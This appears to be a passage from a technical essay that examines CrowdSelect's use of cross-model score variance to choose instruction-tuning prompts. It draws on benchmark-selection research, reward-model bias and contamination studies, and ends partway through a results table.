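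The two-parameter model cannot represent such interactions, because it ranks the language models in the same order on every item. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) therefore uses a model that gives each language model and each item a position in a shared space. The closer a language model is to an item, the higher its predicted chance of answering correctly. Two language models of equal overall ability can then do well on different sets of items.

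To distinguish a model's lasting quirk on a prompt from luck, you need repeated answers from that model to the same prompt. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that the two can't be distinguished with one run per combination of model, item and judge, so it uses three. Magpie-100K-Generator-Zoo has only one answer per model for each prompt, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

### Stability as a check on direction

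The stability measure in CrowdSelect is a check on whether better scores go to better models, with a model's size as a stand-in for its ability. Within each family, Li and colleagues rank the models by number of parameters and again by their scores on the prompt, then calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings and average over the families. Without ties, this amounts to

$$\text{Stab}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho_k, \qquad \rho_k = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n_k(n_k^2-1)}$$

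where *K* is the number of families, *n_k* is the number of models in family *k*, and *d_i* is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means that larger models scored higher in every family, and −1 means that the order was reversed in every family.

Comparing models only within a family prevents the family effect *f* from changing their order, because *f* raises or lowers all the scores in a family equally. Model size also has the advantage of not depending on the reward model. If the reward model is biased in favour of some style, the totals in a classical discrimination estimate will carry the same bias, but parameter counts won't. Larger models may still score higher for a reason other than quality, for example if they write longer answers and the reward model rewards length.

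The measure is coarse, however. Li and colleagues define it as an average over five families, although their list of the 19 models contains six. Llama 3 has only two models, so its correlation can only be +1 or −1. Four families have three models each, which allows four values (1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1). Only Qwen2.5, with five models, has a finer scale. If the scores were random, the average over the six families would have a standard deviation of 0.30 around zero, and the two Llama 3 models would contribute nearly a third of its variance. High values would still be unlikely, since the models in all six families would be in perfect order for only about one prompt in 311,000.

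Stability also ignores how far apart the scores are. A family whose models score 5.00, 5.01 and 5.02 in order of size gets the same stability score of 1 as a family with scores of 1, 5 and 9. Separability measures these gaps but not their direction, so using both comes closer to measuring discrimination than using either one. In its main experiments, CrowdSelect gives stability twice the weight of separability or difficulty. Ranking by separability alone would not penalize a prompt that reverses the order in every family. Under CrowdSelect's weighting, such a prompt could reach at most about half of the maximum total, even if it had the highest variance and difficulty in the dataset, because it would get almost nothing for stability.

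Size remains an imperfect substitute for ability because it doesn't capture differences between families. A recent small model may well be better than an older large one. Correlating the scores with each model's total score over the dataset would capture those differences and put all 19 models on one scale, but it would also reintroduce the family effects and the scorer's biases.

### Choosing benchmark items by variance

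Benchmark design is a favourable place to test the premise because its goal is to separate models. Running a full benchmark is expensive, so researchers look for a few items that give nearly the same results as the whole set.

In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) compared ten ways of choosing such items for models that process speech and other audio. They had 18 models and about 16,000 items from 40 tasks. In each trial they used 12 models to choose the items and calculated how well the other six models' scores on these items correlated with their scores on the full benchmark. The table shows average correlations over 300 trials for five of the methods.

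| How the items were chosen | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items | 200 items | Average from 10 to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 0.525 | 0.716 | 0.756 | 0.804 | 0.742 |
| At random, balanced across tasks | 0.559 | 0.856 | 0.916 | 0.959 | 0.891 |
| Evenly across levels of difficulty | 0.608 | 0.863 | 0.924 | 0.964 | 0.902 |
| Clusters based on an item response model | 0.486 | 0.864 | 0.919 | 0.960 | 0.892 |
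| Clusters based on text, sound and model scores | 0.651 | 0.934 | 0.963 | 0.977 | 0.943 |

Choosing by variance gave the lowest average of all ten methods. It did not reach a correlation of 0.90 even with 1,000 items, while random choice reached it with 83.

Part of this failure may come from poor task coverage rather than from the variance's lack of direction. The full benchmark score weights all 40 tasks equally, and the random method was balanced across tasks by design, but the variance method took the highest-variance items wherever they occurred, so some tasks could dominate the selection. Tasks with right-or-wrong scoring probably had an advantage, because their scores lie at the ends of the scale, where variance can reach its maximum. The experiment therefore shows that ranking a mixed collection by raw variance works badly, but not why. CrowdSelect addresses coverage by drawing equally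 from clusters of similar prompts, and relies on stability to address direction.

The item response method did no better than random choice in that study. It estimated five abilities from only 12 models, and Gan and colleagues suggest that it may have fitted patterns that did not carry over to new models. By contrast, Hofmann and colleagues estimated slopes and difficulties from the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks, then used them to evaluate six other models at many points during pretraining. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, starts with a provisional estimate of a model's ability and gives the model the item with the highest Fisher information at that level. After each answer, it updates the estimate and chooses the next item in the same way, so stronger models receive harder items.

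To test the estimates, the researchers used them to predict how each model would rank on a different benchmark of the same capability. With 10 randomly selected items, predictions based on plain accuracy were off by an average of 20.0 places. Estimating ability with the item response model, still on random items, reduced the error to 14.1, and also choosing the items by information reduced it to 10.1. With 500 items, the three errors were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3. Much of the gain with few items came from accounting for slope and difficulty in the scoring, rather than from selecting items.

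Fluid Benchmarking also avoided faulty questions. Random sets of 100 MMLU items contained an average of 0.75 mislabelled items, while sets chosen by information contained 0.01. A wrong answer key weakens or reverses the link between ability and success. Because the model allows only positive slopes, a mislabelled item tends to get a slope near zero and very little information, even if its variance is high.

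*DISCO* (Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for selecting questions by disagreement. Its method picks the questions on which a pool of models spreads its predictions most widely over the possible answers. It chose 100 of about 14,000 MMLU questions and used them to estimate the accuracy of newer models on the full set. The estimated ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.987 with the true one, compared with 0.933 for 100 random questions and the same estimation procedure. Taking equal numbers of questions from each subject lowered DISCO's correlation slightly, to 0.978, so uneven coverage did no harm here.

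DISCO works without a measure of direction because it estimates accuracy with a trained predictor instead of adding up scores. The predictor learns from the pool's answers and known accuracies, then estimates a new model's accuracy from the probabilities that model gives to each answer choice. If weak models tend to succeed on a question such as P2, the predictor can learn to treat success there as a sign of weakness. The paper's mathematical argument for disagreement also relies on inferring accuracy from answers. It proves that the questions with the most disagreement give the most information about which model in the pool is answering. If every model in the pool has a different accuracy, identifying the model also identifies its accuracy. But a question can identify a model through a harmless quirk, and separability alone doesn't include a predictor that could learn what the quirk indicates.

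DISCO also needs a large pool of models. Its correlation fell from 0.987 with 382 models to 0.969 with 100, 0.844 with 30, and 0.787 with 10. The last two are below the 0.916 that Rubinstein and colleagues got by measuring accuracy on 100 random questions. Shrinking the pool affects both the choice of questions and the training of the predictor, so the drop can't be attributed to the selection alone. The CrowdSelect pool has 19 models, which is in the range where DISCO did worse than random questions.

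## Prompts that split a model pool for other reasons

P3 has the highest variance of the example prompts because model C scored 0 while the other four models scored 8. Model C may have the ability but have scored 0 because it refused a harmless request, hit a limit on answer length, or gave a correct answer in a format that the scorer couldn't read.

A single failed answer matters less in a pool of 19 models, but if it scores 10 points below the rest, it still produces as much variance as a split into groups of nine and ten whose scores differ by about 4.5 points. Raw reward scores have no fixed lower limit, so a failed answer can score far below the others.

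### Bias in the scorer

Suppose four models give equally good answers of 100, 200, 400 and 800 words, and the reward model adds one point each time the length doubles. The scores then have a variance of 1.25, all of it due to length. Length can add more variance for a request for travel ideas than for a question with a one-word answer, because responses to the request can vary more in length.

Xu and colleagues trained the same student model separately on answers from each of seven models, and GPT-4's answers gave the worst results. The student averaged 5.72 on two benchmarks after training on GPT-4's answers, and 16.15 with Qwen2.5-72B's. They suspected a length bias, because GPT-4 writes shorter answers and the benchmarks' judges tend to score those lower. But GPT-4 also came last on the length-controlled win rate, with 6.63 against at least 9.52 for the others. Length can therefore explain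 only part of the gap, and correcting for it would leave any other style bias in place.

A scoring model can also favour models related to it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) graded models on multiple-choice questions using a strong model's answers as the key, so any mistake a model shared with this judge counted as correct. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company or family. The experiment did not include reward models, but a similar bias could affect Magpie-100K-Generator-Zoo, because the three reward models that scored it are built on Llama and Gemma models and both families are in the pool. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method may inherit reward-model biases.

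### Faulty prompts and wrong answer keys

Truong and colleagues list ambiguous wording, a wrong answer key and improper grading as reasons why a benchmark question may be invalid. Improper grading takes the most work to find, because reviewers have to read the models' answers as well as the question.

An ambiguous prompt splits the pool when models interpret it differently and the scorer rewards one interpretation. There is some evidence that selecting questions by how models behave can favour ambiguous ones. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studied a filter that removes test questions if simple classifiers, using one model's internal representations, usually get them right. In two of the datasets, five people had labelled each question. They agreed less on the questions that survived the filter, and less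 still when a stronger model did the filtering. This filter selects for difficulty rather than variance, so it may concentrate ambiguous questions more than selecting for separability would.

A wrong answer key can reverse the ranking of models, because a strong model loses the point for a correct answer and a weaker one can gain it for an error, as on P2. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before reviewers corrected the benchmark and second from the top afterwards. CrowdSelect has no answer key, but a reward model that gives high scores to a common misconception has the same effect.

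One of the full CrowdSelect method's five highest-ranked prompts asks how to install Kaldi, a speech recognition toolkit, on a "Rust-based Debian Buster machine". Debian is a version of Linux and isn't based on Rust, a programming language. The answer printed with the prompt accepts the false premise. If some of the 19 models questioned it and others didn't, part of the spread in their scores would reflect how the reward model rates corrections.

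### Prior exposure and family habits

Models also differ in which test questions they have already seen. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this by giving models only the first part of questions from MATH-500, a public set of 500 mathematics problems. Given the first 60% of a question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B in 3.8%. Given only the first 80%, the Qwen model gave the correct final answer 63.8% of the time. A MATH-500 question that separates Qwen2.5 from Llama 3.1 may therefore be measuring memorization.

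Llama models can have this problem too. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports contamination scores on the related MATH dataset of 26.3% for Gemma-2-2B, 45.9% for Qwen3-4B, 51.2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 70.8% for Falcon3-3B-Instruct. An older model used for comparison, Pythia-1.4B, scored 14.8%. On GSM8K, minimal rewording removed the signs of memorization. Rewording a public question and asking it again is therefore an easy way to find out whether exposure caused a split.

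Verbatim exposure is less of a worry in Magpie-100K-Generator-Zoo because a Llama 3 model generated the prompts. But the prompts probably resemble Llama training data, which could give the two Llama families in the pool a small advantage.

Models from one family tend to share mistakes, even on questions they haven't seen. Kim and colleagues compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected from guessing. In a regression, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to this rate and a shared base architecture added 7.6. Accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers. A pool of 19 models therefore gives considerably fewer than 19 independent results.

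A prompt can seem to separate strong models from weak ones almost perfectly when it only exposes a habit shared by one developer's models. Five of the 19 models in the CrowdSelect pool belong to the Qwen2.5 family. If those five fail on a prompt and all the others succeed, right-or-wrong scoring gives a variance of 0.19, out of a maximum of 0.25. If the three Qwen2 models fail too, the variance rises to 0.244, or 98% of the maximum.

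### The five highest-variance prompts in CrowdSelect

The prompts at the top of the separability ranking are hard to interpret. The table gives possible reasons for the spread in scores on each one, guessed from the prompt's wording.

| Prompt | How ability could split the pool | What else could split it |
|---|---|---|
| Install OpenCV 3.4.6 alongside 4.5.5 on Ubuntu 20.04 | Some models know how to keep two versions from conflicting | Long answers break off early, or the reward model prefers a neatly formatted guide |
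| As a chef, create a dish for demanding food critics | Some models combine flavours more convincingly | Some models play the chef and others reply as an assistant |
| Suggest unusual attractions for an American road trip | Some models know more real places | Some lists are longer or more enthusiastic |
| Recommend high-end tailors in Italy | Weaker models invent names | Cautious models decline to recommend businesses |
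| Compile and install OpenCV 4.5.5 on Ubuntu 20.04 | Some models know the required packages and build options | Long answers break off, or a model repeats a command without end |

Li and colleagues print each prompt with the opening of one answer, but they don't report which models scored high or low on it, how long the answers were, or what a bad answer looked like. Without that information, a reader can't tell a prompt like P1 from one like P3. The dataset includes all 19 answers and their reward scores, so anyone could look up these five prompts and settle much of the question.

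The printed openings suggest that style might play a part. The chef's answer begins "What an exciting challenge!" and the road-trip answer "What an adventure!" If the reward model favours this tone, models that use it will score higher on the prompts that invite it. The reward model also can't run installation commands or check whether a tailor exists, so on all five prompts it has to score answers by whether they look right.

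The two OpenCV prompts are so similar that they are unlikely to have both reached the top five of 100,000 by luck alone, unless the dataset contains a great many like them. The models' scores probably differ consistently on this topic. The cause could be knowledge of the software, as Li and colleagues would hope, but a length limit that cuts off every long installation guide would produce equally consistent differences.

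### Why the top of the ranking contains so much luck

Luck affects the selected prompts more than the dataset as a whole. Suppose all 19 models were equally good on every prompt and their scores differed only by normally distributed random noise of the same size everywhere. The measured variances would still differ from prompt to prompt. Out of 100,000 prompts, the 1,000 with the highest variance would average about 2.1 times the overall mean, and the lowest of them would be about 1.9 times the mean. With a fresh set of answers, the same 1,000 prompts would have no more variance than the rest.

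Real datasets also contain lasting differences between prompts. If these account for half of the variation in measured separability and luck for the other half, a prompt loses on average about half of its excess over the mean when it is measured again. For example, if the mean separability is 10, selected prompts that averaged 30 would average about 20 on remeasurement. This effect, called regression to the mean, is larger when selection is stricter, because prompts further above the mean drop more on average. CrowdSelect keeps only 1%.

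Scores on some prompts also depend more on luck than scores on others. A model asked for an impressive dish may produce a good idea one time and a dull one the next, while its answer to a simple factual question hardly changes. The dish prompt would then have a high variance with every new set of answers, although different models would do well each time. Averaging the variances over repeated measurements wouldn't reveal that they came from luck.

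The size of this effect in CrowdSelect is unknown because each model answered only once. Xu and colleagues generated the answers with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. Running the same model again should return the same answer, but luck is still involved because that answer is only one of many the model might plausibly give, and a small change in the prompt's wording can lead to another. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this way of reducing noise brittle because it works only for exactly the same model. He also counts the formatting of the prompt and the method of extracting the answer as sources of noise.

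Two results suggest that a single model's answers to the same prompt can differ enough to affect training. Xu and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from Gemma-2-9B and had a reward model pick the best and the worst. A student model averaged 13.9 on two benchmarks when trained on the best answers and 12.0 when trained on the worst. For another student model, the figures were 17.4 and 15.1.

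Wang compared pairs of models on the same benchmark questions and found that luck usually accounted for more than half of the question-to-question variation in their score difference. On MATH500, the standard error from luck was typically more than twice the one from lasting differences. Variance is the square of standard error, so lasting differences typically made up less than a fifth of the variance. The calculation leaves out the average gap between the two models, so luck should matter less in a pool that contains both very weak and very strong models. But when two models are similar, one answer from each reveals little about a single question.

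### When the pool changes

Separability depends on which models are in the pool. The newest models in the CrowdSelect pool date from September 2024, so even prompts that measured ability well there may not do so in a later pool.

Research on shortened benchmarks provides the closest evidence on how well such choices carry over to other models. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 ways to estimate a model's accuracy on a full benchmark from 50 of its questions, using 19 benchmarks with results from at least 84 models on each. Every method except plain random sampling used "source" models, whose answers to all the questions were known, to help estimate the accuracy of "target" models.

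When the researchers drew the source and target models at random from the same group, most methods beat a simple average over 50 random questions, and the best method reduced the error by 42%. They then used the weakest half of the models as sources and the top 30% as targets. That method's error was now nearly three times that of the random questions. Only one method still beat random questions on average, by 13%.

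Most of this collapse came from the methods' learned predictions, and much less from their outdated choice of questions. One of the methods that failed worst drew its 50 questions at random and used the source models only to fit a regression, which became inaccurate on stronger models. Another method picked representative questions by clustering and took a weighted average, without a regression. Its error was 5.6 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for random questions. None of the 11 methods ranked questions by variance, so separability could do better or worse.

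The older experiments by Phang and colleagues isolate the effect of question choice, since they only compared models' accuracy on the questions left after filtering. Phang and colleagues repeated the filtering with each of 18 models, and the ranking of the models changed with the filter. A model usually fell several places when the filter was built on the same pretrained model. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. With all scores close to the 33% expected from guessing, small differences could change the ranking. Phang and colleagues suggest combining several different filter models to reduce dependence on any one, which supports using a pool like the one in CrowdSelect.

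A broad pool also makes the selection depend less on any one level of ability. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) divides the range of benchmark scores into ten equal bands and draws its source models from all of them. Such a pool still can't cover models stronger than any in it, so the practical answer is to replace old models from time to time and recompute the variances.

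### Checks before training

The most direct check is to collect several answers per model. If each of *N* models answers a prompt *m* times, *s̄_j* is the average score of model *j*, and *w_j*² is the variance of its own *m* scores (calculated with *m* − 1 in the denominator), an estimate of the lasting variance between models is

$$\text{Sep}_{\text{corr}}(x) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(\bar{s}_j - \bar{s})^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{Nm}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j^2$$

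The first term is the variance of the models' average scores. Averaging *m* answers divides the variance due to chance by *m* but doesn't eliminate it, so the second term subtracts what remains. The denominator here is *N* − 1, which makes the subtraction correct on average.

Suppose each model answers a prompt four times, the models' average scores have a variance of 6, and the typical variance within a model is 8. The corrected separability is then 6 − 8/4 = 4. With only one answer per model, the expected variance across models would have been 4 + 8 = 12, and two thirds of that would have come from chance differences between a model's own answers. The estimate can be slightly negative when the models hardly differ, and a researcher can treat such values as zero.

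Collecting four answers from each of 19 models to all 100,000 prompts would take 7.6 million answers. Ranking the prompts by their existing scores and collecting four new answers per model for only the top 5,000 takes 380,000, a fifth of the number in the original dataset. The second ranking should use only the new answers, because the old scores still contain the chance variation that helped get these prompts selected. The new answers have to come from random sampling or from reworded prompts, since greedy decoding would repeat the old ones.

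Several answers per model don't help against a biased reward model, which will favour the same style every time. A second scorer can. If *s_j* and *t_j* are the scores that two reward models give to the answer from model *j*, the covariance

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(s_j-\bar{s})(t_j-\bar{t})$$

can replace the variance. It is high only if both scorers put the same answers above average. Errors of one scorer that are unrelated to the other's scores cancel out on average. The two sets of scores should first have the same scale over the whole dataset. For Magpie-100K-Generator-Zoo this costs almost nothing, because the dataset already has scores from three reward models. ArmoRM and the larger Skywork model are the best pair, as they come from different developers and build on different base models. A bias that both scorers share will survive, and so will a refusal that both score low.

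A researcher can find splits that depend on one model by leaving out each model in turn, recalculating the variance and keeping the lowest value. P3 falls from 10.24 to 0 without model C, while P1 never falls below 7.5. Leaving out whole families in the same way exposes a prompt on which only the Qwen models fail. If only the strongest model in the pool can solve a problem, the variance also drops to zero without that model. Such a prompt may be very good, so the researcher has to check which model was the exception before rejecting it.

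P2 passes this test as easily as P1. Removing P2 requires a further test for positive discrimination, which also removes many prompts whose scoring is wrong. Yet a statistic for the whole pool can miss a problem that affects only one family. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) develops statistics of this kind, but only for items that are bad for everyone. It does not cover what exam designers call differential item functioning, where a question is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. The family check is still necessary because a prompt can show positive discrimination even if the weaker half of a family fails it because of a shared habit.

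A researcher can correct for length by estimating from the whole dataset how much a longer answer raises the score compared with other answers to the same prompt, subtracting that amount, and recalculating the variance. This accounts for padding, but it also penalizes answers that are longer because they are more complete, such as a good guide to installing two versions of OpenCV. The size of the effect may also vary between types of prompt, and some newer reward models give padded answers lower scores. It seems safer to use the correction to flag the prompts that drop furthest in the ranking as suspicious than to select prompts by the corrected variance.

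Even with these calculations, someone needs to read some of the answers. Comparing the best and worst answers side by side for 50 prompts drawn at random from the selected 1,000 would take a few hours. Refusals, cut-off answers and many faulty prompts are easy to spot. If 20 of the 50 prompts split the models for reasons unrelated to ability, the share among all 1,000 would probably be between about 26% and 54%. Truong and colleagues reduced their experts' work by having a language model review the suspicious questions first and give short reasons. For technical prompts like the two about OpenCV, though, someone would have to run the commands.

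## Whether prompts that separate models also teach one

The argument that Li and colleagues make for training on prompts that separate strong models from weak ones needs four claims:

1. Some model answers the prompt well, so a language model can have the skill.
2. Other models answer it badly, so the skill isn't trivial.
3. The student is among the models that would answer badly.
4. Training the student on the best answer gives it the skill.

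On a scale with fixed ends, high variance can guarantee that the answers' scores are far apart and that the best answer scores fairly well. The variance of a set of scores is at most a quarter of the square of their range. On a scale from 0 to 10, a variance of 10 therefore means that the best and worst answers are at least 6.3 points apart, so the best must score at least 6.3. Raw reward scores don't provide the same guarantee. Nineteen scores between −25 and −15 can have the same variance as nineteen scores between 5 and 15, and the best answer in either group may be poor.

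### Whether the student has anything to learn

Separability contains no information about the student. What the student could gain from a prompt depends roughly on how far its own score falls short of the best one:

$$\text{Room}(x) = \max_j s_j - s_{\text{student}}$$

Prompts P1, P2 and P3 in the example table have almost the same variance, but if the student is model E, the weakest of the five models, only P1 leaves it room to improve. Scores on P1 fall from 9 for model A to 1 for model E, so E has 8 points to gain. On P2, the weaker models do better, and E already gives the best answer. On P3, only model C fails, so E has no room to improve there either.

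For a student with 3 billion parameters, the third claim will often be true anyway. The CrowdSelect pool includes models with up to 405 billion parameters, so if scores on a prompt rise with ability, a small student probably scores near the bottom. But the claim then depends on discrimination, which variance doesn't measure. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the one student in the pool, the room to improve on each of the 100,000 prompts can be calculated by subtraction, but CrowdSelect uses this model's score only as one of 19.

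### What one good answer can pass on

SFT shows the student the best answer and none of the bad ones. In a guide to installing two versions of OpenCV, the part that weaker models get wrong may be a few lines about file paths, surrounded by headings and routine commands that every model produces. Nothing in the answer marks which lines matter. The tokens the student predicts worst do have the largest effect on training, but those include unfamiliar phrasing as well as the file paths.

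The best-scoring answer may also be wrong for a small student. This is how Xu and colleagues explained in 2024 why the largest models' answers often made worse training data than those of medium-sized ones. They compare the problem to giving a college textbook to primary school pupils. Their remedy is to discount a teacher's average reward *r* by the student's average loss *L* on that teacher's answers, which is high when the student finds them hard to predict:

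$$\text{CAR} = \frac{r}{1 + \beta L}$$

They call this the compatibility-adjusted reward and set β to 3. A teacher with a reward of 10 and a loss of 1 gets 2.5, while one with a reward of 8 and a loss of 0.6 gets about 2.9 and ranks higher.

The correction mattered less than the textbook comparison suggests. Averaged over five students, the adjusted reward had a rank correlation of 0.889 with how well the teachers' data worked, and the unadjusted reward from the larger Skywork model reached 0.871. The smaller Skywork model, which CrowdSelect apparently uses, averaged 0.804, with 0.81 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.74 for Qwen2.5-3B, both of which are also CrowdSelect students. These correlations compare whole datasets, each written by one teacher, so they don't show how often the top-scoring answer to a single prompt is the best one to train on.

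CrowdSelect's own results support taking the best answer from the whole pool. On prompts chosen by separability, the four students scored 2.9 to 5.1 points higher on Arena-Hard when trained on the best of 19 answers than when trained on answers from Llama-3.1-405B alone, and 3.7 to 5.7 points higher than when trained on answers from Qwen2.5-72B alone. Some of this gain may come from the reward model and the benchmark's judge scoring the same kinds of answers highly.

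Even a well-chosen answer is useful only if it helps the student with other prompts. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, measured this help without training. They showed a model one example, then checked how much better it predicted the right answers to related prompts. They also measured each example's difficulty for the model by how little the prompt helped it predict the answer.

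The rank correlation between difficulty and helpfulness was 0.39 on one dataset and 0.26 on another. The paper's abstract calls the relationship negative, but the correlations in the body are positive. The most difficult tenth and the most helpful tenth shared 10.1% of their examples on one dataset and 14.4% on the other, compared with about 10% expected by chance, so the hardest examples were hardly more likely than others to be among the most helpful. When Han and Huang fine-tuned models on a tenth of the data, selecting examples by difficulty still worked about as well as selecting them by helpfulness, which suggests that helpfulness as a demonstration is an imperfect guide to usefulness for training. They didn't test variance across models.

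### High separability against low separability

The most direct evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who trained each of four students on the 1,000 prompts with the highest separability and, separately, on the 1,000 with the lowest. Both sets used the best-scoring answers. They ran the comparison with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a student's weights, and with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources by freezing those weights and training a small number of added ones. A third version used full fine-tuning and drew the prompts equally from 10 clusters of similar content. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, which the paper doesn't give for MT-Bench.

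| Training | Student | MT-Bench, low | MT-Bench, high | Arena-Hard, low | Arena-Hard, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Llama-3.2-3B | 4.731 | 5.056 | 81.8 (80.0–83.0) | 83.3 (81.5–85.0) |
| Full | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5.937 | 6.581 | 80.0 (78.7–81.2) | 77.9 (76.4–79.6) |
| Full | Qwen2.5-3B | 6.575 | 7.075 | 76.5 (74.7–78.3) | 74.1 (72.5–76.5) |
| Full | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 6.919 | 7.269 | 81.4 (79.7–83.0) | 83.7 (82.3–84.9) |
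| LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B | 4.631 | 5.040 | 73.8 (72.6–75.6) | 73.2 (71.2–74.3) |
| LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.100 | 6.725 | 69.4 (66.9–70.6) | 72.9 (71.3–74.4) |
| LoRA | Qwen2.5-3B | 6.368 | 6.343 | 74.1 (72.3–75.6) | 74.2 (72.1–75.7) |
| LoRA | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.025 | 6.937 | 80.3 (78.4–81.7) | 78.8 (77.6–80.0) |
| Full, clustered | Llama-3.2-3B | 4.813 | 4.938 | 80.8 (78.8–82.4) | 81.9 (80.4–84.0) |
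| Full, clustered | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.094 | 6.619 | 84.8 (83.1–86.2) | 81.9 (80.2–83.6) |
| Full, clustered | Qwen2.5-3B | 6.856 | 6.875 | 78.0 (76.3–79.8) | 75.7 (73.5–77.8) |
| Full, clustered | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.238 | 7.340 | 82.5 (80.4–83.8) | 82.3 (81.3–83.7) |

On MT-Bench, high-separability prompts did better for all four students with full fine-tuning, two with LoRA and all four with clustering. The average advantages were 0.45, 0.23 and 0.19 points, respectively. On Arena-Hard, they did better for two students with full fine-tuning, two with LoRA and one with clustering, with average differences of −0.2, +0.4 and −1.1 points. The intervals overlap in 11 of the 12 Arena-Hard comparisons.

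Ten wins out of 12 on MT-Bench look like more than luck, although the runs share students and probably many prompts, so they are not 12 independent tests. MT-Bench is also less precise than Arena-Hard, which separated nearly four times as many pairs of leading models, and the advantage disappears on Arena-Hard. Li and colleagues don't explain why the two benchmarks disagree.

Another of their experiments suggests how much scores vary for reasons unrelated to selection. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on increasing numbers of prompts selected by difficulty. With 6,000, 7,000 and 8,000 prompts, it scored 81.8, 78.5 and 81.5 on Arena-Hard and 4.943, 4.825 and 5.093 on MT-Bench. These training sets must largely overlap, yet the differences in score are as large as many of the gaps in the table. The printed intervals don't include this variation, because Arena-Hard computes them by resampling the judgments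 of an already trained model.

The result is somewhat more favourable across reward models. Li and colleagues repeated the LoRA test on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with scores from each of the three reward models in the dataset, and training on high-separability prompts gave the best result each time.

| Reward model | MT-Bench, low | MT-Bench, high | Arena-Hard, low | Arena-Hard, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
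| ArmoRM | 6.468 | 6.493 | 74.3 (72.5–76.4) | 75.6 (73.6–77.2) |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 6.100 | 6.725 | 69.4 (66.9–70.6) | 72.9 (71.3–74.4) |
| Skywork, Gemma 27B | 6.756 | 6.881 | 75.4 (73.3–77.5) | 80.2 (78.5–82.6) |

This was the only student for which high-separability prompts had already given better results on both benchmarks under LoRA, so the other three might not have shown the same pattern. The experiment also included selection by the reward score itself. Students trained on the highest-scoring examples did 23 to 25 points better on Arena-Hard than students trained on the lowest-scoring ones. The separability of the prompt has a minor effect by comparison.

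### The prompts or the answers

With full fine-tuning and no clustering, high-separability prompts beat the random baseline for every student on both benchmarks, by an average of 0.48 points on MT-Bench and 4.5 on Arena-Hard. The prompts with the *lowest* separability also beat that baseline in seven of the eight comparisons. Their average advantage was only 0.03 points on MT-Bench but 4.6 on Arena-Hard.

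The likely reason is that the baseline used random answers, while the high and low sets both had the best answers. According to the paper's appendix, Li and colleagues chose 1,000 prompts at random for the baseline, then chose one of the 19 answers to each prompt at random. A student trained on the baseline therefore saw many answers from the pool's weakest models, so comparing the other sets with it can't show what the choice of prompts contributed.

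This description may be wrong, however. Another table in the paper, which compares ways of choosing answers, has a column labelled "DirectScore", the name of a different baseline. Its MT-Bench score for best answers is 4.406, the same as the figure given elsewhere for random selection. In Li and colleagues' earlier version, the Arena-Hard score and interval match too. If the random baseline used best answers, the choice of answers can't explain its low scores. High separability can't explain the gap either, because low-separability prompts beat the baseline by just as much on Arena-Hard.

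The same table can separate the two choices more cleanly, because it varies the answers while keeping the prompts the same. The student is Llama-3.2-3B.

| Answer used for training | MT-Bench, low | MT-Bench, high | Arena-Hard, low | Arena-Hard, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 19 | 4.731 | 5.056 | 81.8 | 83.3 |
| Random choice from the best five | 4.788 | 5.008 | 82.0 | 80.0 |
| Random choice from all 19 | 4.695 | 4.785 | 79.0 | 80.6 |

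On MT-Bench, the advantage of high separability is 0.33 points with the best answers and 0.09 with random ones. This is roughly what we should expect, because the best of 19 normally distributed scores is on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the best answer stands out most on the prompts with the highest variance. When all the answers are about equally good, it hardly matters which one the student sees. Much of the benefit of high separability on MT-Bench may therefore come from finding prompts where choosing the best answer makes a large difference.

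That benefits anyone who has a pool of answers and a scorer, but it differs from exposing the student to skills it lacks. The Arena-Hard results don't confirm the pattern. High separability is ahead by 1.5 points with the best answers and by 1.6 with random ones, but behind by 2.0 with a random choice from the best five. With a single student, these differences are too small to be conclusive.

The clustered experiments also include random selection. On MT-Bench, clustered prompts with high separability did no better on average than clustered random prompts, scoring higher for two of the four students and lower for the other two. On Arena-Hard, they scored an average of 1.2 points higher. With clustering, random selection gained 0.43 points on MT-Bench and 4.0 on Arena-Hard. Such a large gain from drawing equally from 10 clusters is surprising, because a random draw already resembles the full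 dataset. One possible explanation is that the clustered version used the best answers, but this isn't stated in the paper.

### Giving separability a negative weight

Li and colleagues tried nine sets of weights on each student, including CrowdSelect's weights of 1 for difficulty, 1 for separability and 2 for stability. Difficulty has a weight of 1 in all nine sets. Some sets differ only in the sign of the weight on separability, and a negative sign favours prompts on which the models' scores are close together.

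| Student | Weight on stability | MT-Bench, separability +1 | MT-Bench, separability −1 | Arena-Hard, separability +1 | Arena-Hard, separability −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
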